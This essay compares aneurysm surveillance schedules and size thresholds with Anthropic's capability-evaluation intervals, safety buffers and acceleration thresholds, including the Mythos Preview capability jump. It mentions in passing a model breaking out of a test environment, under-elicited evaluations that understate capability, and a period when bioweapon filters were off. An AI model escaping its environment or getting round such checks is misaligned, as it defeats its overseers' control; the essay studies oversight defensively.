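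In men, 3.0 cm aneurysms grew by an average of 0.13 cm a year and had a 0.05% yearly risk of rupture. At 5.0 cm, growth averaged 0.36 cm a year and the risk was 0.64%. Each extra half-centimetre of diameter roughly doubled the risk of rupture.

Thompson and colleagues then calculated how long a man could go between scans before his chance of passing 5.5 cm reached 10%. The interval was seven years at 3.0 cm, about three years at 4.0 cm and eight months at 5.0 cm. An average 5.0 cm aneurysm would grow only to about 5.2 cm in eight months, but the interval has to be that short because about one in ten grows at 0.75 cm a year or more. Keeping the chance of rupture below 1% would allow longer intervals of nine years at 3.0 cm and 17 months at 5.0 cm. The 10% and 1% limits are judgements about acceptable risk, and the researchers consulted a focus group about them.

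The table compares the intervals RESCAN supports with three schedules doctors have used. The European column comes from the 2019 guidelines of the European Society for Vascular Surgery.

| Aneurysm width | UK trial | NHS screening programme | European guidelines | RESCAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0–3.9 cm | Not enrolled | 1 year | 3 years | Several years |
| 4.0–4.4 cm | 6 months | 1 year | 1 year | About 1 year |
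| 4.5–4.9 cm | 6 months | 3 months | 1 year | About 1 year |
| 5.0–5.4 cm | 3 months | 3 months | 3–6 months | 6 months |

The evidence for these schedules is weaker than the evidence for the size threshold, because no randomised trial has compared one schedule with another. The NHS took its intervals from the MASS screening trial, which used them successfully but didn't test any others. Countries set their own intervals, and in 2013 a man with a 5.2 cm aneurysm would have had four scans a year in England and one in Denmark.

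NICE's *Monitoring for abdominal aortic aneurysm expansion and risk of rupture* looked for evidence on alternatives to the NHS intervals, and NICE's main guideline, *Abdominal aortic aneurysm* (2020), kept them. Changing them would have gained little. Thompson and colleagues estimated that scanning the smallest aneurysms every two years would save £2.57 per man invited to screening, out of a total of about £300. Scanning aneurysms of 4.5 cm or more every six months instead of every three would save £1.51, but slightly more men would die of ruptures. After they put a price on the lost life, the net gain was 10p. Their model also fitted the ten-year MASS results poorly, so it is doubtful whether that 10p is a gain or a loss.

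Checking intervals need to be calculated separately for women, whose aneurysms grow as fast as men's but rupture almost four times as often. At four times the male rate, a woman with a 5.0 cm aneurysm would reach a 1% chance of rupture in about five months, versus 17 months for a man. Thompson and colleagues called for research on intervals for women.

### The dispute over fast growth

Aneurysms in the UK trial grew by an average of 0.26 cm a year, according to Relias Media's *Abdominal aortic aneurysm*. Guidelines treat growth of 1 cm a year, nearly four times that rate, as a reason to act before the aneurysm reaches 5.5 cm. NICE tells doctors to consider repair if an aneurysm is wider than 4.0 cm and has grown by more than 1 cm in a year. The 2019 European guidelines called for prompt referral to a surgeon when an aneurysm grew that fast.

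Wanhainen argues that fast growth is a reason to measure again, not to operate. The arithmetic supports this when scans are close together. A typical 5.0 cm aneurysm grows by 0.09 cm in three months. If the second scan reads 0.2 cm too high, which is within the normal error of ultrasound, the aneurysm will seem to have grown by 0.29 cm, or nearly 1.2 cm a year. If the scans were a year apart, the same error would make it seem to have grown by only 0.56 cm. Frequent scans help catch an aneurysm as it passes 5.5 cm, but they make its growth rate harder to judge.

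The trials can't settle the dispute. The UK trial applied the same growth rule to everyone under surveillance, and surgeons performed only 18 operations because of it, so we don't know how those patients would have fared without the rule.

The two sides differ less in practice than they seem to, because a surgeon who sees a referred patient will normally order a CT scan before repairing anything, and that scan is a second measurement. But CT gives larger diameters than the NHS ultrasound method, so the scan could appear to confirm growth that never happened. Repeating the ultrasound would be a better check, and it takes a few minutes.

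If the repeat scan confirms the growth, the choice matters less than it may seem, because a 4.6 cm aneurysm growing at 1 cm a year will reach 5.5 cm in about 11 months anyway. Measuring again first seems right for a patient who feels well, because a short delay adds little risk and an unnecessary operation could kill him.

Waiting is only for patients without symptoms such as pain. NICE recommends that people with a symptomless aneurysm of 5.5 cm or more see a specialist within two weeks, and people with smaller ones within 12 weeks. If doctors suspect that an aneurysm is causing symptoms, they should do a bedside ultrasound immediately. Once a specialist centre accepts the patient for emergency assessment, the patient should leave for it within 30 minutes.

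### Anthropic's intervals and its sixfold buffer

Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, had both a checking schedule and a numerical safety margin. The company was to evaluate its models each time effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months, to catch improvements made after the main training run. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The evaluations were meant to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective compute to reach a dangerous capability.

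With these two numbers, a model could pass one evaluation, grow fourfold before the next, and still be a factor of 1.5 short of the danger. The margin also gave Anthropic time to prepare safeguards, which mattered because, according to GovAI, the company had committed to pausing development and deployment if adequate safeguards weren't ready before a model reached the next level.

In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and reported four shortfalls. It had finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It had changed the tasks in one evaluation without updating the policy. Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation methods, such as letting the model make several attempts and keeping the best. In one domain, the evaluations were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Anthropic judged that these shortfalls posed at most minimal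 risk to the safety of its models.

The delay in the evaluations was indeed trivial. If effective compute grows ninefold in a year, as in Anthropic's example of normal progress, it grows about 2% in three days. Weak elicitation is more serious because it makes a model look less capable than it is. The missing buffer is the most serious problem, because Anthropic could not confidently predict how a model would perform with six times the effective compute. It relied on rough predictions, and thought this acceptable while capabilities improved fairly smoothly with scale.

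Anthropic responded by lengthening the interval from three months to six, explaining that the shorter one had forced its teams to rush. That is a fair reason, since a careful evaluation every six months may well be more useful than a poor one every three. But it concerns staff time and doesn't address how far a model can improve in six months. The NHS kept its shorter intervals even though RESCAN had growth records from thousands of patients to support longer ones.

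The new rules kept the fourfold compute trigger but replaced the sixfold buffer with a judgement. Anthropic now had to argue that a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds, using informal estimates of how further scaling would change its results. In the policy's change log, Anthropic described a precise buffer as an aspirational goal that the science of evaluation was not yet mature enough to support.

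Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in February 2026, switched to a calendar schedule, with a risk report every three to six months. Since July, a report can describe Anthropic's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so the next report may come out about seven months after the date the last one covers. Anthropic also allows itself 30 days to analyse a riskier internal model, but that period starts only when it decides that the model is riskier, so it never starts if nobody notices the added risk.

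Doctors scan more often as an aneurysm approaches the threshold. Anthropic's policy has no such rule, but Anthropic suggests it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with milder safeguards. An early threshold could also trigger more frequent evaluations, with little added burden while models are far from danger.

More frequent checks help only if the tests can still detect increases in capability. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) quotes Anthropic's August risk report on a model that it was using internally and did not plan to release. The company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier reports because its most concrete tests no longer captured such increases. Repeating those tests every week would not have helped, just as weekly scans would not help if the scanner could not measure anything wider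 than 5 cm.

### A trigger based on the pace of progress

Anthropic's AI research threshold includes a rule much like the surgeons' growth rule. A company can cross the threshold even if no single model can replace its researchers, provided that AI progress as a whole becomes twice as fast. In Anthropic's example, effective compute would then grow 81-fold in a year instead of ninefold.

Under the current policy, the pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must be plausible that automated research, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for much of the increase. The trend must also seem likely to accelerate further if it continues.

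Anthropic has had trouble wording this threshold. Some readers of version 3.0 thought that doubling researchers' productivity would be enough, so Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 that progress itself must double. Twice as much research effort doesn't necessarily produce twice as much progress. In version 3.4, Anthropic addressed the case where a chip shortage would have halved the pace of progress, but AI tools bring it back to normal. Progress is then twice as fast as it would have been without AI, but the threshold is not met because the overall pace has not risen. Anthropic wants to detect the start of a loop in which AI improves AI ever faster, and a steady pace isn't good evidence of one.

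A change of pace also affects how much protection a fixed interval gives. The table applies Anthropic's example figures to its old rules.

| | Normal pace (9-fold a year) | Doubled pace (81-fold a year) |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in three months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| Growth in six months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| Time to use up the sixfold buffer | 9.8 months | 4.9 months |

A six-month interval would have fitted comfortably inside the old buffer at the normal pace, but not at the doubled pace. An interval set in months needs revising whenever the pace changes, whereas one set in effective compute automatically becomes shorter in calendar time as the pace increases, provided the developer can measure effective compute.

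The pace of AI progress is hard to measure for the same reason as aneurysm growth. The best models have recently gained about 16 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each score is uncertain by about 3.5 points either way. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores is uncertain by about five points either way. At the recent pace, two models released six months apart should differ by eight points, but the measured gap could be anything from 3 to 13. At double the pace, it could be 11 to 21. These ranges overlap, so six months of data might not reveal a doubling. A year of data would reveal it clearly, but only after a full year of faster progress.

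Anthropic has experienced this delay. Zinner reports that on 2 November 2026 the company added an admission to its stock-market filing that it had in the past failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. To allow for this, the policy counts a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. This is sensible when evidence comes late, but outsiders can check a forecast only if they see what went into it.

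The measurements so far have been very close to the threshold. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. The evaluator METR used the private version of the report to calculate a factor of 1.97, which on the example figures would mean 76-fold growth a year instead of 81-fold. No measurement of AI progress is precise enough to distinguish those. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that the company's models had crossed the threshold by 15 July, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low. These findings are consistent because METR describes the threshold as an early warning, and a trigger with a safety margin should go off while the risk is still low.

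That review was part of a wider assessment, in which METR interviewed Anthropic's staff and analysed internal data the company provided between mid-August and late October. According to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI was much of the reason. Readers can't fully check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it was open to more than one interpretation.

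Wanhainen's advice to measure again works less well for AI models. A patient can have another ultrasound the same afternoon, before the aneurysm changes. But a developer that waits for another generation of models to confirm a doubling will already have built them by the time it acts. It would do better to start with easily reversible precautions, such as more monitoring, and keep measuring while they are in place.

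It could also look for earlier signs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. AI's share of the research should rise before benchmark scores do, because the research comes before the model it produces. Nobody yet knows how reliably this share predicts a later acceleration in AI development.

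### Incidents and near misses

Tenderness led to nearly one in four of the operations under the UK trial's rules. The closest equivalent in AI is an incident in which a model does something its evaluators thought it could not do, such as breaking out of a test environment.

When a model does something dangerous, the incident can be better evidence of its capabilities than a low test score, because it shows the model is able to do it. A confirmed incident should outweigh a series of reassuring test results, just as a surgeon takes a painful 4.5 cm aneurysm seriously even though it is below the 5.5 cm threshold. Anthropic's policy does not specify any type of incident that would require a new evaluation.

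Such a rule would need careful wording. A patient's pain is evidence about one aneurysm, but millions of people use the same AI model, so some alarming reports are inevitable. If every report led to a full evaluation, staff would soon stop taking the reports seriously. A workable rule might require a new evaluation whenever investigators confirm that a model has done something its last evaluation had ruled out.

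Other incidents reveal a failure of the safeguards but nothing new about the model's abilities. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports one that lasted eleven months. Anthropic disclosed it in its August risk report, which also downgraded the company's February verdict on its own safety. This resembles a clinic discovering that some of its patients had dropped off the scanning list. Their aneurysms may be no worse than expected, but the clinic can no longer assume that its policy has been protecting them.

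Those eleven months also suggest that a developer has to look for its own failures, whereas a patient with a tender aneurysm feels the pain and has good reason to report it. Anthropic plans to log all critical activity in its AI development and to use AI to search the logs for security threats and worrying behaviour by people and models. It also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, and to have them report incidents.

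## Smooth growth in aneurysms and jumps in AI capability

Regular checks protect people only if little can change between checks. The measured quantity, the risk it indicates, and the harmful event can each change gradually or suddenly. An aneurysm widens by a few millimetres a year and its risk of rupture rises gradually, but the rupture takes minutes. In AI, measured ability can jump from one model to the next, and the risk can jump even when measured ability stays the same.

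### Gradual risk, sudden rupture

*Using predictions from a joint model for longitudinal and survival data* (Sweeting, 2017) estimates how the risk of rupture changes with an aneurysm's width, using scans of 1,122 men from MASS, the British screening trial, with 33 ruptures among them. Each extra millimetre multiplied the risk by 1.09. For an aneurysm growing at 0.3 cm a year, the model gives a risk of about 0.9% a year at 5.4 cm and 1.0% at 5.6 cm, so a man's risk is only slightly higher just after he passes the 5.5 cm threshold than just before.

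That smoothness is partly an assumption. Sweeting's formula can't produce a sudden rise at any particular width, and he extrapolated above 5.5 cm because most men had surgery at that point. Thompson and colleagues, using a much larger collection of records, found a steeper rise, by a factor of 2 every half-centimetre compared with about 1.5 in Sweeting's model. Their rise was also gradual.

In the dispute about fast growth, Sweeting's figures also give surgeons some reason to take it seriously when it is confirmed. If one of two equally wide aneurysms is growing 1 mm a year faster, it has 1.78 times the risk of the other. It would take nearly 7 mm of extra width to raise the risk as much. The confidence interval runs from 1.22 to 2.61, so the effect could be much smaller.

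A gradual rise in risk doesn't give an individual patient any warning. Of the 25 ruptures in the UK Small Aneurysm Trial, 15 happened in aneurysms whose last recorded width was 5.5 cm or less. Cochrane found that most ruptures under surveillance happened above the threshold, but its count also includes the American trial, and some of the 15 aneurysms had probably grown since their last scan.

The 5.5 cm threshold keeps the average risk low without predicting who will have a rupture. According to *Safety of Men With Small and Medium Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms Under Surveillance*, 31 men in the NHS screening programme had ruptures while under surveillance between 2009 and 2017, and 29 of them died. The yearly risk of rupture was still below 1% in every size group.

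### Whether aneurysms grow in steps

Surveillance also relies on aneurysms growing gradually, and some researchers have doubted that they do. *Monitoring the biological activity of abdominal aortic aneurysms Beyond Ultrasound*, a review, describes many aneurysms as growing in bursts between dormant periods. Vega de Céniga, Gómez and colleagues (2008), in *Analysis of Expansion Patterns in 4-4.9 cm Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms*, took CT scans every six months and concluded that growth was mostly irregular and unpredictable. If so, a man could have several reassuring scans and then pass 5.5 cm long before the next one.

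But their method would have made even steady growth look irregular. They counted an aneurysm as growing only if it widened by at least 0.2 cm since the previous scan. An aneurysm growing at a constant 0.3 cm a year gains 0.15 cm in six months, so it would seem dormant until a measurement error pushed the difference to at least 0.2 cm.

*Evaluating Growth Patterns of Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Diameter* (Olson et al., 2021) used better data, from CT scans taken every six months for two years in 254 patients in a drug trial. Growth was steady in 70% of them, staccato in 3% and exponential in 4%, with no clear pattern in the other 23%. None of the 92 men whose aneurysms started below 4.25 cm reached the threshold for repair within two years, but 21 of the 44 whose aneurysms started at 4.75 to 5.0 cm did.

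*Three-dimensional growth and biomechanical risk progression of abdominal aortic aneurysms* (Siika, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2023) followed 100 patients for an average of five years, using software to measure each aneurysm from a three-dimensional model. A straight line fitted the growth well in 87% of patients. The study also compared some of its measurements with clinical records. In one case, the recorded width stayed level and then jumped, while the software measurements showed continuous growth. Clinic staff round their readings and may not know exactly where a colleague last measured, so at least some apparent jumps come from how the aneurysms were measured.

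This was a weak test of steady growth, because 52 of the 100 patients had only three scans. Suppose an aneurysm measures 4.0 cm, then 4.2 cm, then 4.8 cm at equal intervals. Its growth rate has tripled, but a straight line still accounts for 92% of the variation, more than the 90% that Siika and colleagues required. The scans were also years apart on average, so they could have missed a burst lasting a few months. Olson's six-monthly scans are more convincing on this point.

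Growth varies between patients. Liao, Kartsonis and colleagues (2026), in *Individualized Growth In Abdominal Aortic Aneurysms*, found that some aneurysms sped up over time while others slowed down. Average growth rose from 0.08 cm a year in the smallest quarter of their measurements to 0.32 cm in the largest, and the spread between patients widened. But they had fewer than three scans per patient, too few to show the shape of anyone's growth curve.

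The strongest recent evidence for growth in steps comes from the part of the aorta in the chest. *Non-Linear Size Effects and Episodic Progression in the Ascending Aorta* reports that 81% of patients with measurable growth had it in distinct episodes. In most patients with abdominal aneurysms, growth seems better described as steady, though in a minority it may come in bursts.

The safety margin can be small because most aneurysms grow little between scans. At a typical 0.33 cm a year, growth between three-monthly scans is about 0.08 cm, less than the error of an ultrasound reading. *Small Abdominal Aortic Aneurysm Surveillance, Management, and Outcomes* (Kuczmik, Liedl and colleagues, 2026) reports faster growth, of at least 0.5 cm a year, in 33 of 299 patients. At 0.5 cm a year, an aneurysm gains about 0.13 cm between scans. An aneurysm would have to grow at 2 cm a year, six times the typical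 rate, to gain half a centimetre in three months.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the trend before it

Anthropic tracks its models on its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A straight line through eight of its leading models, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, rises by 13.6 points a year. Claude Mythos Preview, released two months later, scored about 5.8 points above that line, which put it about five months ahead of the trend (5.8 ÷ 13.6 = 0.43 years). If Opus 4.6 was exactly on the line, Anthropic's best score rose by about eight points in those two months, compared with the just over two points expected from the trend.

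Nine days after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which was only 1.0 point above the same trend line and within its error.

The size of the jump is uncertain. In the system card for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic says that few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely, and that a different reasonable selection of benchmarks could have changed its score. The company also fitted one straight line to its models' scores before a chosen breakpoint and another to the scores after it, then divided the later slope by the earlier one. Depending on the breakpoint, progress had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3. The highest figure comes from starting the later line at Opus 4.6, so it depends almost entirely on two models released two months apart.

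Sources also disagree about the cause of the jump. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, while Mowshowitz, in *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, attributed the result to the model's extra size. Both could be true, and under either explanation the jump could be a one-off. It would be more worrying if earlier AI models had done much of the research, because each model might then speed up the next.

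Anthropic interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from AI. It admits that this is its most direct evidence but the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details are sensitive. Staff who used Mythos Preview estimated that it made them about four times as productive as working without AI. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double the overall pace of progress, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, and that doubling the pace would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large. But this calculation is about how Mythos Preview would affect work on later models, not how Anthropic built Mythos Preview.

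The next few releases suggested a single step more than a lasting change of pace. Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.8, released in May, did not go beyond Mythos Preview, and placed Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on the expected trend for AI research. The Opus models are weak evidence because they belong to a smaller model class. METR later estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, which suggests that the pace did eventually increase.

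### The chance of crossing a threshold between checks

Jumps change how much protection a schedule gives. Suppose growth is steady, and let *d* be the distance below the threshold at the last check, *g* the average growth per year, *t* the time to the next check in years, and *s* the standard deviation of the error in predicting the next value. Then:

chance of crossing = Φ((*g* × *t* − *d*) ÷ *s*)

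Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below the point x standard deviations above the mean, so Φ(0) is 50%, Φ(−1) is 16% and Φ(−2) is about 2%. Thompson and colleagues used a similar calculation to set scan intervals.

Now suppose that jumps of size *J* also happen at random, λ times a year on average. The chance of at least one jump before the next check is:

*j* = 1 − e^(−λ × *t*)

and the chance of crossing becomes:

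(1 − *j*) × Φ((*g* × *t* − *d*) ÷ *s*) + *j* × Φ((*g* × *t* + *J* − *d*) ÷ *s*)

This averages the intervals with and without a jump, weighted by how common each is, and leaves out the small chance of two jumps in one interval.

The table applies these formulas to a 5.2 cm aneurysm and an AI model 10 points below a threshold on Anthropic's index. The aneurysm grows 0.33 cm a year on average, with a standard deviation of 0.22 cm between patients. Measurement error has a standard deviation of 0.1 cm. The AI figures assume growth of 13.6 points a year and a prediction error of two points. The last column adds a jump as large as Mythos Preview's every two years on average.

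| Time to next check | Aneurysm at 5.2 cm | AI, steady growth | AI, with occasional jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | Under 0.1% | 4% |
| 6 months | 18% | 5% | 24% |
| 12 months | 55% | 96% | 98% |

With checks every six months, occasional jumps in capability raise the chance of crossing the threshold from about 5% to about 25%. To bring it back to 5%, the developer would have to start acting 14 points below the threshold (a year's progress at the trend rate) instead of 10 (nine months' progress).

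More frequent checks help less when capability can jump. If a model is four points below the threshold, a jump of 5.8 points takes it across. If jumps happen once every two years on average, the chance of one within a year is 39%, however often the developer checks. More frequent checks would only reveal the crossing sooner.

The frequency of jumps is the least certain input. Among nine models, Mythos Preview is the only large departure from Anthropic's line. One jump is consistent with a true average of anywhere from 0.03 to 5.6 jumps over the same period, so the estimate could be many times too high or several times too low. Surgeons can measure the spread of growth rates in thousands of patients, whereas the AI industry has a few dozen leading models to learn from.

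AI developers have an easier task than surgeons in one respect. An aneurysm keeps growing between scans, but a trained model doesn't change until somebody changes it, and the developer decides when to build the next one. A company that evaluated every new model before anyone used it could catch a jump of any size. But it might not have adequate safeguards ready, and staff often use a model internally before its evaluations are complete. The safety margin then mainly gives the company time to prepare.

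### The debate over emergent abilities

Researchers were arguing about jumps in AI capability well before Mythos Preview. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) collected tasks on which small models did no better than guessing while larger ones did well. It called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so extrapolating from the smaller models' scores could not have predicted it.

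Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. Suppose a sum has a five-digit answer and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If its accuracy on each digit rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, its score on whole answers rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. The underlying ability improves steadily, but the score stays near zero and then rises sharply. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined in one large collection of tests appeared under two scoring methods, exact match and multiple choice.

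Their explanation is convincing for much of the early evidence, but the jumps can still be dangerous, because causing harm is often all-or-nothing too. An attacker whose exploit is nine-tenths correct doesn't get into the system. Evaluators should therefore give partial credit for early warning and use complete success to judge the danger. Britain's AI Security Institute does something like this with its simulated networks, scoring models by how many steps of an attack they complete. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack on one of these networks, Cooling Tower, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

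Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) examines whether AI progress has departed from its earlier trend. It fits eight kinds of curve to past results on four measures and checks how well each curve predicts later results, mainly up to six months ahead. Three of the measures gave strong evidence of acceleration: an index of mathematical ability, the Epoch index, and METR's time horizon (the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate).

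The best predictions overall came from fitting two straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for earlier models. In that fit, reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as earlier models. But several smoothly accelerating curves predicted almost as well, so the results don't show whether there was a sudden break.

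Individual scores on Epoch AI's index suggest a break in the trend during 2024. The best score rose by 6.5 points in the 14 months from GPT-4 to Gemini 1.5 Pro in May 2024, then by ten points in the seven months to OpenAI's reasoning model o1 in December. The confidence intervals for Gemini 1.5 Pro and o1 do not overlap, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference between them. Over the next 11 months, the best score rose by another 12 points, in smaller steps.

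The fourth measure, based on a set of machine-learning tasks called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each task and can't use outside tools, and developers have not focused their training on such work. The measure also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which may have been too little to reveal a break. The three measures that did accelerate mainly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can train models intensively because a computer can check the answers. Abilities that are harder to check, possibly including much of practical biology, may have improved more slowly.

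### Sudden changes that an aneurysm cannot undergo

A 4.8 cm aneurysm can't grow to 5.8 cm overnight, but an AI company can replace one model with a much stronger one in a day. The new model may be larger, as Mythos Preview was, or trained in a new way, as OpenAI's o1 was. OpenAI's cyber assessment moved from High to Critical with a single new model, Astra.

A model can also become more capable after release without further training, because people find better prompts and build better tools for it. Anthropic asked 18 of its staff whether Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Only one thought so, but four gave it a 50% chance with three more months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that both numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with them. Still, these answers suggest that an assessment made at release could be out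 of date within months. The developer can keep testing a model it hosts, but once it publishes the weights, outsiders can improve the tools without telling anyone.

Removing safeguards increases the risk without changing the model's ability. Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without its safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. If someone stole the weights or found a reliable way around the filters, attackers would gain that help immediately, but the model's capability scores would stay the same. The same would be true if Anthropic switched its filters off by mistake, as it did for 11 months with its contractors' chats.

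Copying has a similar effect. A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, limited mainly by computing power. If each attempted attack has a one in 1,000 chance of success, 3,000 independent attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. Defenders benefit too. The security company Palo Alto Networks said the newest models had done a year's worth of testing for weaknesses in under three weeks.

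Running many copies of a model can also make it seem a bigger advance than it is. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined serious software flaws reported by 21 organisations, including companies that had early access to Mythos Preview. The number of flaws reported was 142% above its 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to help secure important software, so part of the rise may have come from running models far more. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if as much money had been spent on running them.

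Capability evaluations can detect a stronger model and, if repeated, the effect of better tools. They can't detect missing safeguards or a thousandfold increase in copies, because those change what people do with an ability the model already has. Developers need separate triggers for these changes, such as a new risk assessment before they widen access or cut the price sharply.

### General forecasts and specific thresholds

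People who expect AI progress to remain predictable can point out that a combined index has been fairly smooth. Eight Anthropic models followed a straight line closely enough for the company to notice when the next one departed from it, and even that departure was only about five months' progress. A reasonable safety margin could absorb it. The sixfold buffer in Anthropic's first policy was worth 9.8 months at the normal pace. With checks every three months, a five-month jump would use up eight months of the buffer at most. With checks every six months, it could use up 11 and exceed it. (This assumes that a month of progress on the index corresponds to a month of growth in effective compute.)

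But an average can rise smoothly even when each ability in it appears suddenly. Suppose a hundred abilities each go from 0% to 100% in a single day, on dates spread evenly over three years. Their average rises by just under three points a month, in almost a straight line. Someone watching the average could predict it very well, but not which ability would appear next. Similarly, the yearly rupture rate among thousands of patients is stable, though each rupture is sudden.

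Capability thresholds concern specific abilities, and these changed unevenly even across three consecutive leading Anthropic models. The table shows their results on three of the company's tests of AI research ability.

| Test | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up the training of a language model | 16.5 times | 34 times | 52 times |
| Training a four-legged robot to move (best score) | 19.5 | 21.0 | 30.9 |
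| Writing a compiler (share of hard tests passed) | 69% | 66% | 77% |

On the robot test, nearly all the improvement came with Mythos Preview. On the language-model test, Opus 4.6 made the larger proportional gain, doubling the previous result. The compiler score fell slightly before it rose. No one could have predicted any of these patterns from the overall index alone. Anthropic did not use these results to decide whether the model had crossed its threshold.

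Cyber ability gives a clearer example, because it prompted Anthropic to restrict access to Mythos Preview. Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity benchmarks into a separate index and found the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Mythos Preview's lead on Anthropic's general index was smaller, at five months, but the confidence interval for cyber ability is wide and the two trends cover different models, so the jump in cyber ability may have been no larger than the general one.

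Even "cyber" is too broad a category. Most of the benchmarks measure how well a model exploits a known flaw, and Mythos Preview was clearly much better at that than earlier models. Epoch AI found less evidence of a leap in discovering flaws. The maintainers of curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, reported that the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. They had already used other AI tools on the code, so there may have been little left to find.

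A model can also be close to one threshold and far from another. Anthropic judged Mythos 5 to be well below its human engineers in AI research, but was much less sure than with previous models where the model stood relative to the higher biological threshold.

Specific tests seem better than a general index for deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold. A general index is still useful for planning, because it indicates roughly when a much more capable model is likely, and so when evaluators and safeguards need to be ready. The margin should be based on the largest jumps in the dangerous ability itself. If the top of Epoch AI's range is right, the margin in cyber should allow for as much as 13 months of progress in one release.

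An index for each kind of danger would be a good compromise, but building one in time is difficult. Epoch AI published its cyber index in June, two months after Mythos Preview appeared. Scores on many of the benchmarks in use that April were already near the maximum, which hid the gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Some evaluators had also tested only an early version of the model. Two harder benchmarks released later, ExploitBench and ExploitGym, helped reveal the gap. To detect the next jump when it happens, evaluators need to have tests ready that current models mostly fail.

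## What can stand in for a randomised trial of an AI threshold

Even a perfect measurement of AI capability would not show whether a threshold is in the right place. Surgeons learned that they could safely wait until an aneurysm reached 5.5 cm by randomising patients and counting deaths, which nobody can do with AI catastrophes. But researchers can run trials on parts of the problem, such as whether a model helps novices in a laboratory, and combine the results with weaker evidence. Heart surgeons have worked in a similar way for decades, using a threshold for aneurysms in the chest that was set without a randomised trial.

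### What made the aneurysm trials possible

The UK trial enrolled 1,090 people with much the same condition, and what happened to one patient had no effect on the others. There are only a few dozen leading AI models, and the harm from one would spread beyond its users. If someone used an unprotected model to make a contagious virus, the virus would also kill people who used protected models or none at all, so there would be no separate control group.

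Surgeons were willing to randomise patients because they didn't know whether early surgery or surveillance was safer, and both were acceptable care. A developer can't ethically remove safeguards for half its users to see whether more people die.

Deaths in the UK trial were also common enough that about 1,000 patients gave it a good chance of detecting a fall in five-year deaths from 38% to 29%. If deaths had been a hundred times rarer and surgery had cut them by the same proportion, from 0.38% to 0.29%, the trial would have needed about 150,000 patients. Trials of rarer outcomes do need more patients. *The TEAM trial*, a plan for a study of aneurysms in the brain, called for about 2,000 patients and ten years to detect a fall from 8% to 4%. The MASS screening trial enrolled 67,770 men. *Final follow-up of the Multicentre Aneurysm Screening Study (MASS) randomized trial* (Thompson, Ashton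 and colleagues, 2012) reports 224 aneurysm deaths after 13 years among the men invited for a scan and 381 among the others, or about 0.7% against 1.1%.

Suppose AI has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year and safeguards would halve that chance. To detect the difference, researchers would need to watch about 9,300 separate worlds, half of them with safeguards, for a year each.

Finally, the risk stayed the same during the UK trial: a 4.6 cm aneurysm was about as dangerous in 1998, when the results came out, as in 1991, when the trial began. If a trial of an AI model took seven years, almost everyone would have stopped using the model years before the results came out.

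### The threshold for the ascending aorta

The ascending aorta is the first part of the aorta, where it rises from the heart. An aneurysm there can rupture or dissect. In a dissection, the inner layer of the wall tears and blood forces the layers apart. Many patients die before they reach a hospital, and about a fifth of those who get there die from emergency surgery. Planned surgery is much safer, so surgeons again have to choose a size at which to operate. They have mostly used 5.5 cm here too, but the evidence for it is very different.

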